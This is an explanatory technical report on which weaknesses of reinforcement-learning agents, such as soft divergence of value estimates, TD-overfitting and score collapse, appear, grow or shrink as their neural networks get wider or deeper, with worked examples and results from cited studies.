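# Which weaknesses of reinforcement learners appear or grow as their networks get larger

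## How reinforcement learners work and what it means to enlarge them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go, StarCraft II and Atari games, and to control simulated and real robots. Most of these agents now use neural networks, functions with thousands to billions of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts a little at a time. In this report, a classical reinforcement learner is an agent that learns from reward in this way and contains no pretrained language model.

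Language and image-recognition models have improved steadily and predictably with larger networks and more data, but reinforcement learners have improved less consistently. Adding parameters without losing performance remains hard, as *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, and most agents have stayed small. Even if a larger agent scores higher, it might still predict its own future reward badly, or exploit a loophole in a carelessly written reward more thoroughly than a small one would. Understanding which faults grow with the network first requires knowing what the network computes and where its training data come from.

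### The learning loop

At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and picks an action. The environment then produces a new observation and a number called the reward. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns observations into actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game. The observation often shows only part of the environment's state, as when a robot in a maze sees only the corridor ahead, and then the agent needs some memory of what came before.

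Training aims at the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and at $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a mild incentive to reach rewards sooner.

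A value function predicts the return. $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. An agent with the correct $Q$ for the best possible policy could act optimally just by taking the highest-value action in each state. Real agents have to learn an estimate, which is called the critic in many designs.

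The obvious way to learn $V$ is to play many episodes to the end and average the returns. This works, but returns vary a great deal from one episode to the next, so it takes a lot of episodes. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead adjusts the estimate after every single step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the learning rate $\eta$ is the fraction of the gap that one update closes. The target is $r + \gamma V(s')$.

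In an example environment with two states, the agent starts in A, moves to B with no reward, then leaves B with a reward of 1, and the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true values are $V(B) = 1$ and $V(A) = 0.9$. Both estimates start at 0, and $\eta = 0.5$.

| After episode | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Truth | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first episode the estimate for A doesn't change, because its target is $0.9 \times V(B)$ and $V(B)$ is still 0. In the second episode the target for A is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, and the estimate moves halfway there. The reward therefore affects the estimate for B first and the estimate for A one episode later.

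Bootstrapping means updating one value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate. It reduces the amount of data needed, but it also passes errors from one estimate to another. If $V(B)$ had wrongly reached 3 after the third episode, the next update would raise $V(A)$ from 0.45 to 1.575, although no episode in this environment can return more than 1. A table of values would limit the spread of the error, because updating the entry for A doesn't change the entry for B. A neural network computes both values with the same parameters, so an update meant for A can also change $V(B)$.

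Q-learning applies the same idea to actions:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The target uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent took a different one. The data can therefore come from an older version of the agent, random play or a human. Learning about one way of acting, or policy, from data gathered by another is called off-policy learning. On-policy methods need fresh data from the current policy.

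### The main algorithms

Five algorithms account for most of the experiments on network size.

- DQN (deep Q-network, 2015) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. It became famous for learning Atari games from screen images, and beat human players at several of them. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimated value, and now and then it takes a random one so as to keep exploring.
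- A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy, the actor, alongside a critic that estimates $V$. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes that action more likely. It is on-policy.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is also an on-policy actor-critic method. It limits how far one round of updates can move the policy, which makes training steadier.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) is off-policy, and researchers use it mostly where actions are continuous quantities such as the forces at a robot's joints. Its critic estimates $Q$, and its objective includes a bonus for randomness in the policy.
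- AlphaZero learns board games by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, guided by a network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Training then pulls the network towards the results of the search and of the finished games.

DQN and SAC store past experience in a replay buffer as transitions, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state. They train on random batches from the buffer, so each transition can be reused many times. Murphy explains that mixing moments from far apart in the agent's history makes training more stable than learning from a run of near-identical frames. The replay ratio is the number of updates per new step of experience.

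With or without a buffer, the data keep changing. An image classifier trains on a fixed set of photographs, but an agent's policy determines which states it visits, so every improvement in the policy brings different data. An agent that can't yet find the entrance to a dungeon, for example, has no experience of dungeons to learn from. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, give this dependence of the data on the policy as a reason to doubt that lessons about scale from supervised learning carry over. With bootstrapping, the training targets change too, because they contain the network's own estimates. The capacity that suits the early data, meaning how much the network can represent, may therefore not suit the later data.

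### What can grow

"Scaling up" an agent can mean increasing its network's width, the number of units in each layer, or its depth, the number of layers. A layer that connects 256 units to 256 others has about 65,500 weights. Doubling the width to 512 raises that to about 262,000, four times as many, while adding a second layer of the original width only doubles the count. Two agents with the same number of parameters can therefore differ widely in width and depth.

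The effect of enlarging an agent also depends on which network grows. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025) varied the sizes of the actor and critic separately on sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot-arm tasks. Shrinking the actor barely reduced performance when the critic was 1,024 units wide, but performance dropped substantially when the actor was 1,024 units wide and the critic was 400 or 200. For practical purposes, "a larger agent" in this paper therefore means one with a larger critic.

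Apart from the network itself, training runs differ in how many frames of experience the agent gathers, how many updates it makes, and how much computation the whole run uses. Zheng and colleagues calculate total compute as the number of arithmetic operations per frame times the number of frames. At a fixed budget, a network that needs twice the operations per frame therefore sees half as many frames. Their best Craftax agent at a budget of $10^{18}$ operations used about 26.5 million operations per frame, which allowed about 38 billion frames. Because of this tradeoff, comparing two networks at equal compute can give the opposite result from comparing them at equal data.

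Published methods often scale several of these at once. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling DRL for Decision Making*, sort well-known methods by whether they scaled data, the network or the training budget. Of the fifteen methods their table lists under network size, four scaled only the network. The other eleven also collected more data, raised the replay ratio or otherwise changed the training budget. The table classifies whole methods, so a paper can still contain an experiment that scales only the network. High scores mislead for the same reason. Zheng and colleagues reached 54.0 percent on the Craftax benchmark, where the best earlier published result was 20.6 percent, but their agent trained on 135 billion frames and the earlier one on 4 billion.

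Even the famous agents are small by the standards of language models. AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, had about 139 million parameters, and OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, had about 158 million. Most others had fewer than 50 million. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent of 2023 reached 533 million, with a smaller agent as its teacher early in training. The largest recent case of online learning from reward appears to be in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, where Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained critics of 16 million, 64 million, 256 million and 1 billion parameters by temporal-difference learning on 80 robot tasks at once. The larger sizes seem to have been useful because the tasks were varied. When the agent learned a single humanoid task at a time, gains levelled off at around 64 million parameters, whereas the multi-task agent was still improving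 beyond 250 million.

Most reinforcement learners have between two and five layers. Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, increased the depth to 1,024 layers and saw large gains. Their agents learned to reach commanded goals without any reward signal, so the result applies to learning from reward only by analogy. The same caution applies to the transformer policies of up to 736 million parameters in *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026), because they learned offline from recordings of other agents' play, and their own behaviour did not change their training data.

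### The test beds

Four families of tasks recur in the experiments.

The Arcade Learning Environment offers dozens of Atari games. The agent sees a small colour image and chooses among joystick movements and a fire button. Researchers usually report a human-normalised score,

$$\frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

so that 0 means no better than random play and 1 means human level. If random play scores 200 points in some game and a human 7,000, an agent with 1,900 points gets 0.25. The traditional training budget is 200 million frames. A newer benchmark, Atari-100k, allows 100,000 interactions on 26 games, which its creators picked in 2019 as within reach of existing methods. That choice left out games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to explore for a long time before it finds any reward.

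Procgen is a collection of games that automatically generate new levels, so an agent can't do well by memorising one layout. Several scaling experiments use its space shooter, Starpilot.

In the DeepMind Control Suite, the agent moves simulated bodies by setting forces at their joints. The hard tasks involve a dog and a humanoid. The maximum return per episode is 1,000, so dividing returns by 1,000 puts every task on a scale from 0 to 1.

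Craftax is a survival game with generated worlds where the agent gathers materials, fights and descends through underground levels. The agent sees only its surroundings and inventory, so it needs memory. Because the game is long and has many separate achievements, it reveals much more than a single Atari score about which skills an agent has gained or lost along the way.

### Judging the effect of size

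When a researcher enlarges a network and measures a weakness at each size, there are four possible results. The weakness appears if small networks lack it and larger ones have it. It worsens if small networks have it and larger ones have more of it. It persists if size makes no clear difference, and it shrinks if larger networks have less of it. Researchers can't classify a weakness this way until they have measured it at two or more sizes, even if a single example is alarming.

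Conflict between tasks is an example of the last verdict, a weakness that shrinks. When an agent learns many tasks with one network, an update that helps one task can point in the opposite direction from the update another task needs, and the two partly cancel. Nauman and colleagues compared these directions at several network sizes and found fewer conflicts as the parameter count rose. But a verdict is specific to a training recipe as well as to a range of sizes. In the same experiments, the score of a plain SAC agent fell as its critic grew, while agents with normalisation layers and shortcut connections kept improving.

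In a fair test of network size, only capacity should vary, but other settings can easily change too. In *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, performance improved as the offline transformers grew from 32 million to 308 million parameters, then seemed to level off at 736 million. But the largest network didn't fit in memory at the usual batch size (the number of examples per update), so it trained with batches of 384 while the others used 1,024. The plateau might be due to the network's size or to the smaller batch.

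The other training settings need fresh tuning at each size, even though this seems to break the first condition. Settings that suit a small network can cripple a large one, and the experiment then measures bad tuning instead of the effect of size. Zheng and colleagues searched a grid of seven learning rates and seven batch sizes, with four network sizes, at each of seven compute budgets. The best batch size rose clearly with the budget, while the best learning rate hardly changed. For their main comparison of network sizes, they chose both settings by budget, so all networks with the same budget shared them. This is much better than using the same settings throughout, but it doesn't tune each size separately.

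The experiment also has to be run several times with different random seeds, because chance in early exploration can lead identical agents to learn different behavior. Murphy warns that results can vary so much between runs that it is difficult to draw valid conclusions. He relays a recommendation to report the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. Zheng and colleagues ran ten seeds for every configuration in their comparison of network sizes.

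The last condition is a measure of the weakness that doesn't depend on the score. A larger agent may score lower because its value estimates have gone wrong, because it has stopped learning new things, or because it has explored less, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. A fault can also leave the score unchanged. For example, an agent whose critic overestimates the value of every action by the same amount still picks the right one. Comparing the critic's prediction in a given state with the return the agent then collects would measure this error directly.

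### Why the amount of data matters

An experiment could meet all of these conditions and still mislead readers who apply its result to a different amount of training. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that a line of work on Atari made this mistake. Researchers who designed agents for 100,000 interactions compared them with the methods that had done best at 200 million frames, assuming the ranking would hold.

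Korkmaz trained seven variants of DQN at both budgets. Three of them, C51, QRDQN and IQN, learn the whole distribution of possible returns, while the others learn only its average. Korkmaz treats these three as inherently higher in capacity. Methods of this type had led at 200 million frames, but at 100,000 interactions the dueling network had the best median score, 0.230, compared with 0.094 for C51 and 0.053 for IQN. The dueling network is a simple 2016 design that estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. Comparisons that left it out had made newer methods look better. DrQ, which adds image augmentation to a dueling network, had a reported gain of 82 percent over a data-efficient version of the distributional agent Rainbow. Its gain over the plain dueling network was 11 percent, and a later reimplementation of DrQ did worse than the plain network.

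The theoretical half of the paper suggests why rankings might flip. It concerns a simpler learner, whose value estimate is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features. Regret is the total reward lost, compared with the best policy, over $K$ episodes. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the worst-case regret for episodes of a given length grows as

$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,\mathcal{I}K$$

where $\mathcal{I}$, the inherent Bellman error, measures how badly the features can represent the targets of value learning. The first term is the price of having many weights to estimate, and the second is the price of a model too crude for the task. More features raise the first and, if they are good features, lower $\mathcal{I}$. The second term grows faster with $K$, so it dominates in the end.

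An example with invented numbers shows this reversal. A small model has $d = 25$ and $\mathcal{I} = 0.02$, and a large one has $d = 100$ and $\mathcal{I} = 0.001$. After 10,000 episodes, the formula gives 3,500 for the small model and 10,100 for the large one. After 4 million episodes, it gives 450,000 for the small model and 240,000 for the large one, so the large model has become the better choice even though neither model changed.

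The experiments are weaker evidence about capacity than about rankings. The seven algorithms differ in what they learn and how they learn it, and none of the comparisons simply widens or deepens a network. At the small budget, Korkmaz also gave every algorithm the settings from the DrQ paper, which suited a method built on the dueling network and may have favoured it. The ranking also depends on which average is used. By mean score, a variant called double Q-learning (0.317) and C51 (0.311) are slightly ahead of the dueling network (0.292). The warning about rankings still holds. A claim that larger networks suffer more from some weakness needs the training budget stated with it, because a large network that looks worse after 100,000 interactions may not have had enough data yet.

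## Value estimates that grow far beyond the truth

On Atari, researchers usually clip each reward to lie between −1 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, no return can then exceed $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$, and most games allow far less. Suppose an action's true value, the return the agent's policy would really earn after taking it, is 20. A critic that estimates 30 overestimates the value, while one that estimates 1,000 predicts a return that no policy could earn. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) call the second case soft divergence in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. They track the largest absolute estimate, so −1,000 would also count. In unbounded divergence, the estimates keep growing until the computer can't represent them as numbers.

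### Why estimates come out too high

Q-learning tends to overestimate even when its errors are random, because its target uses the highest estimate among the next actions, which is likely to be too high. Suppose four actions are all truly worth 10, and each estimate is off by +2 or −2 with equal probability. The maximum is 12 unless all four errors are negative, which happens one time in sixteen, so the average maximum is 11.75, a bias of 1.75. Bootstrapping then passes this bias back to earlier states, where another maximum adds to it. If every update added a bias of 1, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the total bias would reach $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, enough to push any positive value past the Atari ceiling.

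Double Q-learning keeps two estimates, trained on different experience. It uses one to pick the best next action and the other to estimate that action's value. In the example, if their errors are independent, the second estimate of the chosen action is 12 or 8 equally often, so the bias disappears.

Deep agents usually use a version that takes less computation. Many already have a target network, an older copy of the network that stays fixed for thousands of updates and is then refreshed. Double DQN uses this copy for its second estimate. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that Double DQN's average score on 49 Atari games was about twice DQN's with the same settings and four times DQN's with tuned ones.

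Double DQN evaluates actions with an older copy of its network, which shares most of the network's errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) compared predictions with the returns that followed and found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games, all but Montezuma's Revenge. The paper's own agent trains two value functions, each using the other in its targets. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and scored 31 percent higher overall. When the two value functions had entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low and the gain in score was only 23 percent, so reducing the bias further doesn't guarantee better play. The method in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty from each estimate based on the critic's uncertainty about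 the return.

### The deadly triad

Maximisation bias builds up to a limit, but a different mechanism can make errors grow without one. It requires the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto named the deadly triad in their textbook. Function approximation computes all values from shared parameters, so an update to one state's value can also change the value used in its own bootstrapped target. An on-policy learner soon visits the state whose value it changed by accident and corrects it, but an off-policy learner may rarely update that state.

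The standard example, which John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997, has two states and a single weight $w$. The estimated value of the first state is $w$, and that of the second, which follows it, is $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose the learner only ever updates the first state, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1:

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(0.99 \times 2w - w) = 1.098\,w$$

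The target is always nearly twice the estimate, and raising the estimate raises the target too. The weight $w$ starts at 1 and grows to 2.5 after 10 updates, 107 after 50 and about 11,500 after 100.

Updates to the second state would pull the weight back down. If that state leads back to itself, its target is $0.99 \times 2w$, slightly below its estimate of $2w$, and each update there multiplies $w$ by 0.996. It takes 24 of these updates to cancel one update of the first state. An on-policy agent makes enough of them if it stays in the second state for a long time. If a learner samples both states equally often, its weight still grows by about 9 percent with each pair of updates.

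Van Hasselt and colleagues then added one learnable number, $u$, which starts at 0. The two values become $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$. Both values still shoot up at first, but the updates that raise $w$ also raise $u$. As $u$ grows, the ratio between the values falls from 2 towards 1. In the version where the second state leads back to itself and the learner samples both states equally, $u$ climbs towards 48. The second value is then only 2 percent above the first, so the updates that lower the values outweigh those that raise them, and both values fall back to zero.

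### The Atari experiments

Adding one parameter had stopped the example from diverging, and a table of values doesn't diverge at all. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore predicted that larger, more flexible networks would diverge less easily. They tested this on variants of DQN with four update rules, which differ in whether the current network or the target network selects the next action, and in which of the two estimates that action's value.

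| Update rule | Picks the next action | Supplies its value |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Current network | Current network |
| Target Q-learning | Target network | Target network |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Target network | Current network |
| Double Q-learning | Current network | Target network |

They also varied how many steps of real reward the agent counts before it bootstraps (1, 3 or 10). Another setting controlled how strongly the agent favours replaying transitions with large errors, which makes the data more off-policy. The four network sizes ranged from 64 hidden units to 512, with the convolutional layers widened in proportion. With DQN's usual image size, these networks have from about 45,000 to 2.7 million parameters. They ran each of the 336 settings three times on 57 games for roughly 20 million frames.

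No run diverged without bound, but 61 percent of the Q-learning runs showed soft divergence. Estimates often rose past a million and then fell back below 100, much like the values in the two-state example with the extra parameter.

The prediction about size was wrong. With Q-learning, 53 percent of runs with small networks soft-diverged, and 67 percent did with larger ones. With double Q-learning, the rate was about 10 percent at every size. Size also mattered less than the other two parts of the triad. Going from 1 step of real reward to 10 cut the rate of soft divergence under Q-learning from 94 percent to 21 percent, and favouring high-error transitions more strongly raised it from 52 percent to 77 percent.

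Runs with impossible value estimates generally played worse, but the best scores came from the larger networks. The best setting was a large network with plain Q-learning, 10-step returns and uniform replay. Some Q-learning runs played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, presumably because the actions were still in roughly the right order. A larger network could therefore be more prone to soft divergence and still be the better choice.

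### Why the prediction failed

The prediction assumed that a network with more capacity keeps its states further apart, as a table does. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, give a way to check this. To a first approximation, an update on one state-action pair $j$ changes the value of another pair $i$ by

$$\Delta Q_i \approx \alpha\, K_{ij}\, \rho_j\, \delta_j$$

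where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\rho_j$ is how often $j$ appears in the data, and $\delta_j$ is the gap between its target and its estimate. $K_{ij}$ measures how much the two pairs share parameters that matter to both. In a table, $K_{ij}$ is zero for any two different pairs. All three parts of the triad appear in the formula, since $K$ comes from function approximation, $\rho$ from the off-policy data and $\delta$ from bootstrapping.

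Achiam and colleagues measured $K$ in untrained networks of one to four hidden layers and 32 to 256 units, on data from three simulated robots. A pair's influence on other pairs, relative to its influence on itself, increased with depth but showed no clear relation to width, so widening a network didn't make it more like a table. A pair's influence on itself tended to rise with width, so at a fixed learning rate each update moves a wider network's values further and may overshoot.

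Van Hasselt and colleagues made their networks wider but not deeper and used the same learning rate, 0.0001, for every size. Some of the rise from 53 to 67 percent might therefore come from steps that were too large for the wider networks. This is an inference from different networks on different tasks, and retuning the learning rate at each size would test it.

Double Q-learning's low rate of soft divergence could come from correcting the maximisation bias or from taking its values from a frozen network, since it does both. Inverse double Q-learning corrects only the bias, and 33 percent of its runs soft-diverged. Target Q-learning only freezes the network, and it and double Q-learning were the two most stable rules. Freezing the value in the target therefore seems to have helped more than correcting the bias, because an update can't raise its own target while the frozen copy is fixed.

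Freezing the target doesn't always prevent divergence. In the two-state example with one weight, a learner that fits the frozen target exactly still multiplies $w$ by 1.98 at each refresh, so freezing only slows the divergence. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the general point that target networks steady learning without changing where it ends. But *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves that several off-policy learners with fixed features converge when a target network is combined with a penalty on large weights and limits on how far the target network can move.

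The proof most relevant to network size is by Che, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation*. They also studied learners with fixed features, and found that a target network and surplus parameters together guarantee convergence under conditions where neither does alone. Extra capacity could therefore be useless or harmful in plain Q-learning but helpful once the targets are frozen. Guarantees for neural networks that cover sampled data and delayed targets remain scarce, according to *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (2026).

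Experiments with frozen targets fit this pattern. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) used eight small environments where the correct values could be calculated. Its main method, fitted Q-iteration, computes all the targets, holds them fixed while the network fits them, then repeats. The paper compared each result with the best approximation the same network could represent. Small networks often ended far from their own best approximation, while large ones came closer, probably because the network has to represent every intermediate value function as well as the final one. Estimates diverged in only 0.9 percent of the experiments. Large networks also did best in tests of SAC with different network sizes. Overfitting to limited data did occur, but it did less harm than the errors of a network that was too small.

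### Batch size and small critics

More recent agents train much larger critics, with normalisation layers and other changes that prevent the worst instability. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) studied two SAC-based designs of this kind in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*. They varied the critic's width from 256 to 4,096 units, the batch size from 4 to 4,096 transitions, and the replay ratio from 1 to 8. They also measured the TD error, the gap between the critic's estimate and its bootstrapped target, on transitions kept out of training.

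On a task where a simulated humanoid has to crawl, larger batches generally reduced the critics' error on the training data, but their effect on held-out error depended on the critic's width. For critics 256 or 512 units wide, larger batches often left held-out error flat or raised it. For wider critics, larger batches kept reducing it until the batches became too large. The researchers call the small critics' problem TD-overfitting. Larger critics had lower errors on both sets of data, whereas in ordinary overfitting a model with too much capacity memorises its training data.

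In their explanation, a small critic has to reuse the same features for many states. A large batch averages out the noise in the updates, so the critic moves more directly towards its current targets and fits some transitions at the expense of others. The target network then copies the critic, and these errors become part of the next targets. Small batches give noisier updates that don't push as consistently in a bad direction.

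Fu, Rybkin and colleagues tested whether the targets caused the problem by training a second, passive critic to fit the main critic's targets without influencing them. When the main critic was 512 units wide, even a passive critic of 2,048 units had a high held-out error, which increased during training in some runs. When the main critic was 2,048 units wide, passive critics of 512 or 1,024 units fit its targets quite well. Most of the problem therefore came from the poor targets that a small main critic produces, and enlarging the network that fits them helped much less.

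They summarised the largest safe batch size with a fitted formula,

$$\tilde{B} \approx \frac{a}{\sigma^{\alpha}\,(1 + b\,N^{-\beta})}$$

where $N$ is the model size, $\sigma$ is the replay ratio, and the other symbols are positive constants estimated from the runs. A larger model allows larger batches, up to a ceiling that falls as the replay ratio rises. At a replay ratio of 8, the best batch size differed about 40-fold between the smallest and largest models. The penalty for missing it was moderate: batches 8 to 16 times too large required about 30 percent more data to reach the same performance, and batches 8 to 16 times too small about 52 percent more.

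Comparing network sizes at a single batch size can therefore favour either the smaller or the larger networks. Van Hasselt and colleagues used batches of 32 throughout, which might have suited their small networks better than their large ones, though they trained a different kind of agent.

A critic can have a small TD error even when its values are far from the truth. If its estimates are all exactly 100 too high and the discount factor is 0.99, its targets are too high by $0.99 \times 100 = 99$, so its TD error is only 1. The 2025 experiments show that wider critics agree better with their own targets on new data, but they don't show that these critics predict the agent's actual returns more accurately.

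### Low-rank critics

Even if larger critics are better, they may use up some of their capacity fitting errors in their targets. In *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026) limited how a large critic could change during training. They froze its main weight matrices at their random starting values and trained only a correction to each, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix, a rank-96 correction has about 490,000 weights instead of 4.2 million, and can change the matrix in at most 96 independent directions. This method, called LoRA, is commonly used to adjust pretrained language models, but here the critic learned from scratch.

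The first test used a chain of 15 states whose true values could be calculated. When the critic trained directly on those values, the unrestricted network was the most accurate. When it trained on bootstrapped targets with off-policy data, networks restricted to small corrections were more accurate, and a rank-1 correction had the lowest error.

On seven difficult dog and humanoid tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the benefit depended on the size of the critic.

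| Critic | Parameters in unrestricted critic | Average return, unrestricted | Average return, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, 512 units wide | 4.6 million | 701.1 | 701.3 |
| 4 blocks, 1,024 units wide | 34.8 million | 719.7 | 777.2 |

Zhuang and colleagues conclude that overfitting becomes more severe as the critic grows. Their unrestricted critic still improved with size, by about 19 points, but the low-rank one improved by 76. A larger critic can therefore be better than a small one and still fall further short of what its size allows. This is a different comparison from the one behind the 2025 finding that held-out error falls with width, so the two results are compatible. The low-rank method also raised the average from 625.1 to 755.1 in a single-task version of Nauman and colleagues' design, with a critic of 136 million parameters, so the benefit isn't specific to one architecture.

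The evidence that overfitting is the cause is less clear than the gain in returns. The table compares only two critic sizes, and the larger critic is both wider and deeper. On one dog task, the low-rank critic had both the highest return and the lowest held-out TD error. On a task where a humanoid robot walks over rough ground, it again had the highest return but not the lowest held-out error. The study compares the critics' estimates with true values only on the 15-state chain, so the improvement may partly come from easier optimisation.

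### The verdict for each update rule

In plain Q-learning, soft divergence worsens as networks get larger, at least for Atari networks of up to a few million parameters trained at one learning rate. In double Q-learning, it persists at a low rate. Target Q-learning and inverse double Q-learning also showed no clear trend, so soft divergence probably persists in both, though this is less certain. Modern SAC-type critics use slowly changing target networks. The closest weakness measured in these critics, TD-overfitting, shrinks with width, but the low-rank results suggest that a large critic still loses some performance to errors in its own targets.

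It isn't yet clear whether ordinary overestimation, meaning how far a prediction exceeds the return that follows, grows with network size. Nagarajan and colleagues measured it directly on 57 games, but they changed how the value functions shared layers and data and didn't test a range of network sizes.

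## Lower scores from wider and deeper networks

Agents with standard networks often score lower as those networks grow, even though a larger network can represent everything a smaller one can. Normalisation and residual connections largely solved a similar problem with depth in early image classifiers. Normalisation rescales the numbers inside a layer to keep them in a steady range. A residual connection adds a layer's input $h$ to its output, giving $h + F(h)$, so the layer only has to learn a correction.

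Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, tested whether normalisation and residual connections would let reinforcement learners use deeper networks. Their agents learned 15 tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite from camera images. A convolutional encoder, a stack of layers that detect patterns in small patches of an image, turned each image into a list of features. The actor and the critic each had two hidden layers and took those features as input. Giving both of them four hidden layers raised scores on some tasks but lowered them on many others. Replacing them with deeper networks that had normalisation and residual connections also lowered many scores, and on some tasks the agent learned almost nothing.

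The drop was especially clear for DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic method for continuous actions. These are its average returns after 500,000 frames, out of a possible 1,000:

| Task | Small network | Large network | Large network with spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 967 | 107 | 975 |
| Walk on two legs | 477 | 6 | 740 |
| Balance a pole, sparse reward | 1,000 | 11 | 1,000 |
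| Stand on one leg | 404 | 3 | 797 |
| Reach a target | 756 | 77 | 802 |

On a pole-balancing task, Bjorck and colleagues found that a large critic's error on its own replay buffer climbed far above a small critic's. Overfitting had seemed the obvious explanation for the lower scores, since these agents learn from little data, but an overfitted critic would have a low error on its buffer. The large critic's gradients, which determine the direction and size of each parameter's update, also grew during training and spiked sharply.

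They traced the spikes to how the actor learns. Its updates depend on how the critic's estimate changes with the action, so the gradient passes back through every layer of the critic. If each of eight layers can stretch a signal up to threefold, together they can stretch it up to $3^8 = 6{,}561$ times. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest stretching factor, which limits that factor to 1. With this change, a SAC-based agent had a higher average return with the large network than with the small one on all 15 tasks, though some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

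The usual remedies have not solved this problem. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained networks of 2.4 million to 80 million parameters on ten Atari games. Their main agent was PQN, a recent form of Q-learning that has no replay buffer or target network and relies on normalisation for stability. Its score still collapsed as they added layers. DQN and Rainbow, which combines DQN with six later improvements, also got worse as their networks grew, and PPO collapsed on two simulated robot tasks.

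Some agents do improve with larger networks. The agent in *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) generally scored higher on nine control tasks as its layers widened from 128 to 1,024 units, although the gains slowed near the top of that range. Whether a larger network helps therefore depends on details of the network and its training.

### The connection after the encoder

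An Atari agent's encoder produces a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where on the screen a pattern occurs. Dense layers, in which every unit connects to every input, then turn the maps into action values. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most of the harm from enlarging the network arises at the connection between the encoder and the dense layers.

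They trained Rainbow on 20 Atari games for 200 million steps, with five runs per game. Making every layer four times as wide lowered the score. They then kept the encoder at its original size and widened only the first dense layer until the network had as many parameters as the fully enlarged one. The two networks scored nearly the same, so widening that layer alone was enough to reproduce the drop.

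The connection between the encoder and the first dense layer grows quickly. If the encoder produces 32 maps of 11 by 11 numbers, the dense layer receives $11 \times 11 \times 32 = 3{,}872$ inputs. With 512 units in that layer, the connection has about 2 million weights.

| Network | Maps | Units | Weights in the connection | Weights with average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 512 | 2.0 million | 16,384 |
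| Four times the units | 32 | 2,048 | 7.9 million | 65,536 |
| Four times the maps and units | 128 | 2,048 | 31.7 million | 262,144 |

Quadrupling the width of both the encoder and the dense layer multiplies the number of weights connecting them by 16, to 31.7 million. If the encoder stayed the same, the dense layer would need 8,192 units to reach that number.

The last column shows the effect of Sokar and Castro's repair, global average pooling. It replaces each map with the average of its values:

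$$\frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{121}}{121}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_{121}$ are the values in one 11 by 11 map. Averaging reduces 128 maps to 128 numbers, so connecting them to 2,048 units takes only $128 \times 2{,}048 = 262{,}144$ weights. Averaging also discards each pattern's position within its map, so the encoder presumably has to represent position by which maps are active.

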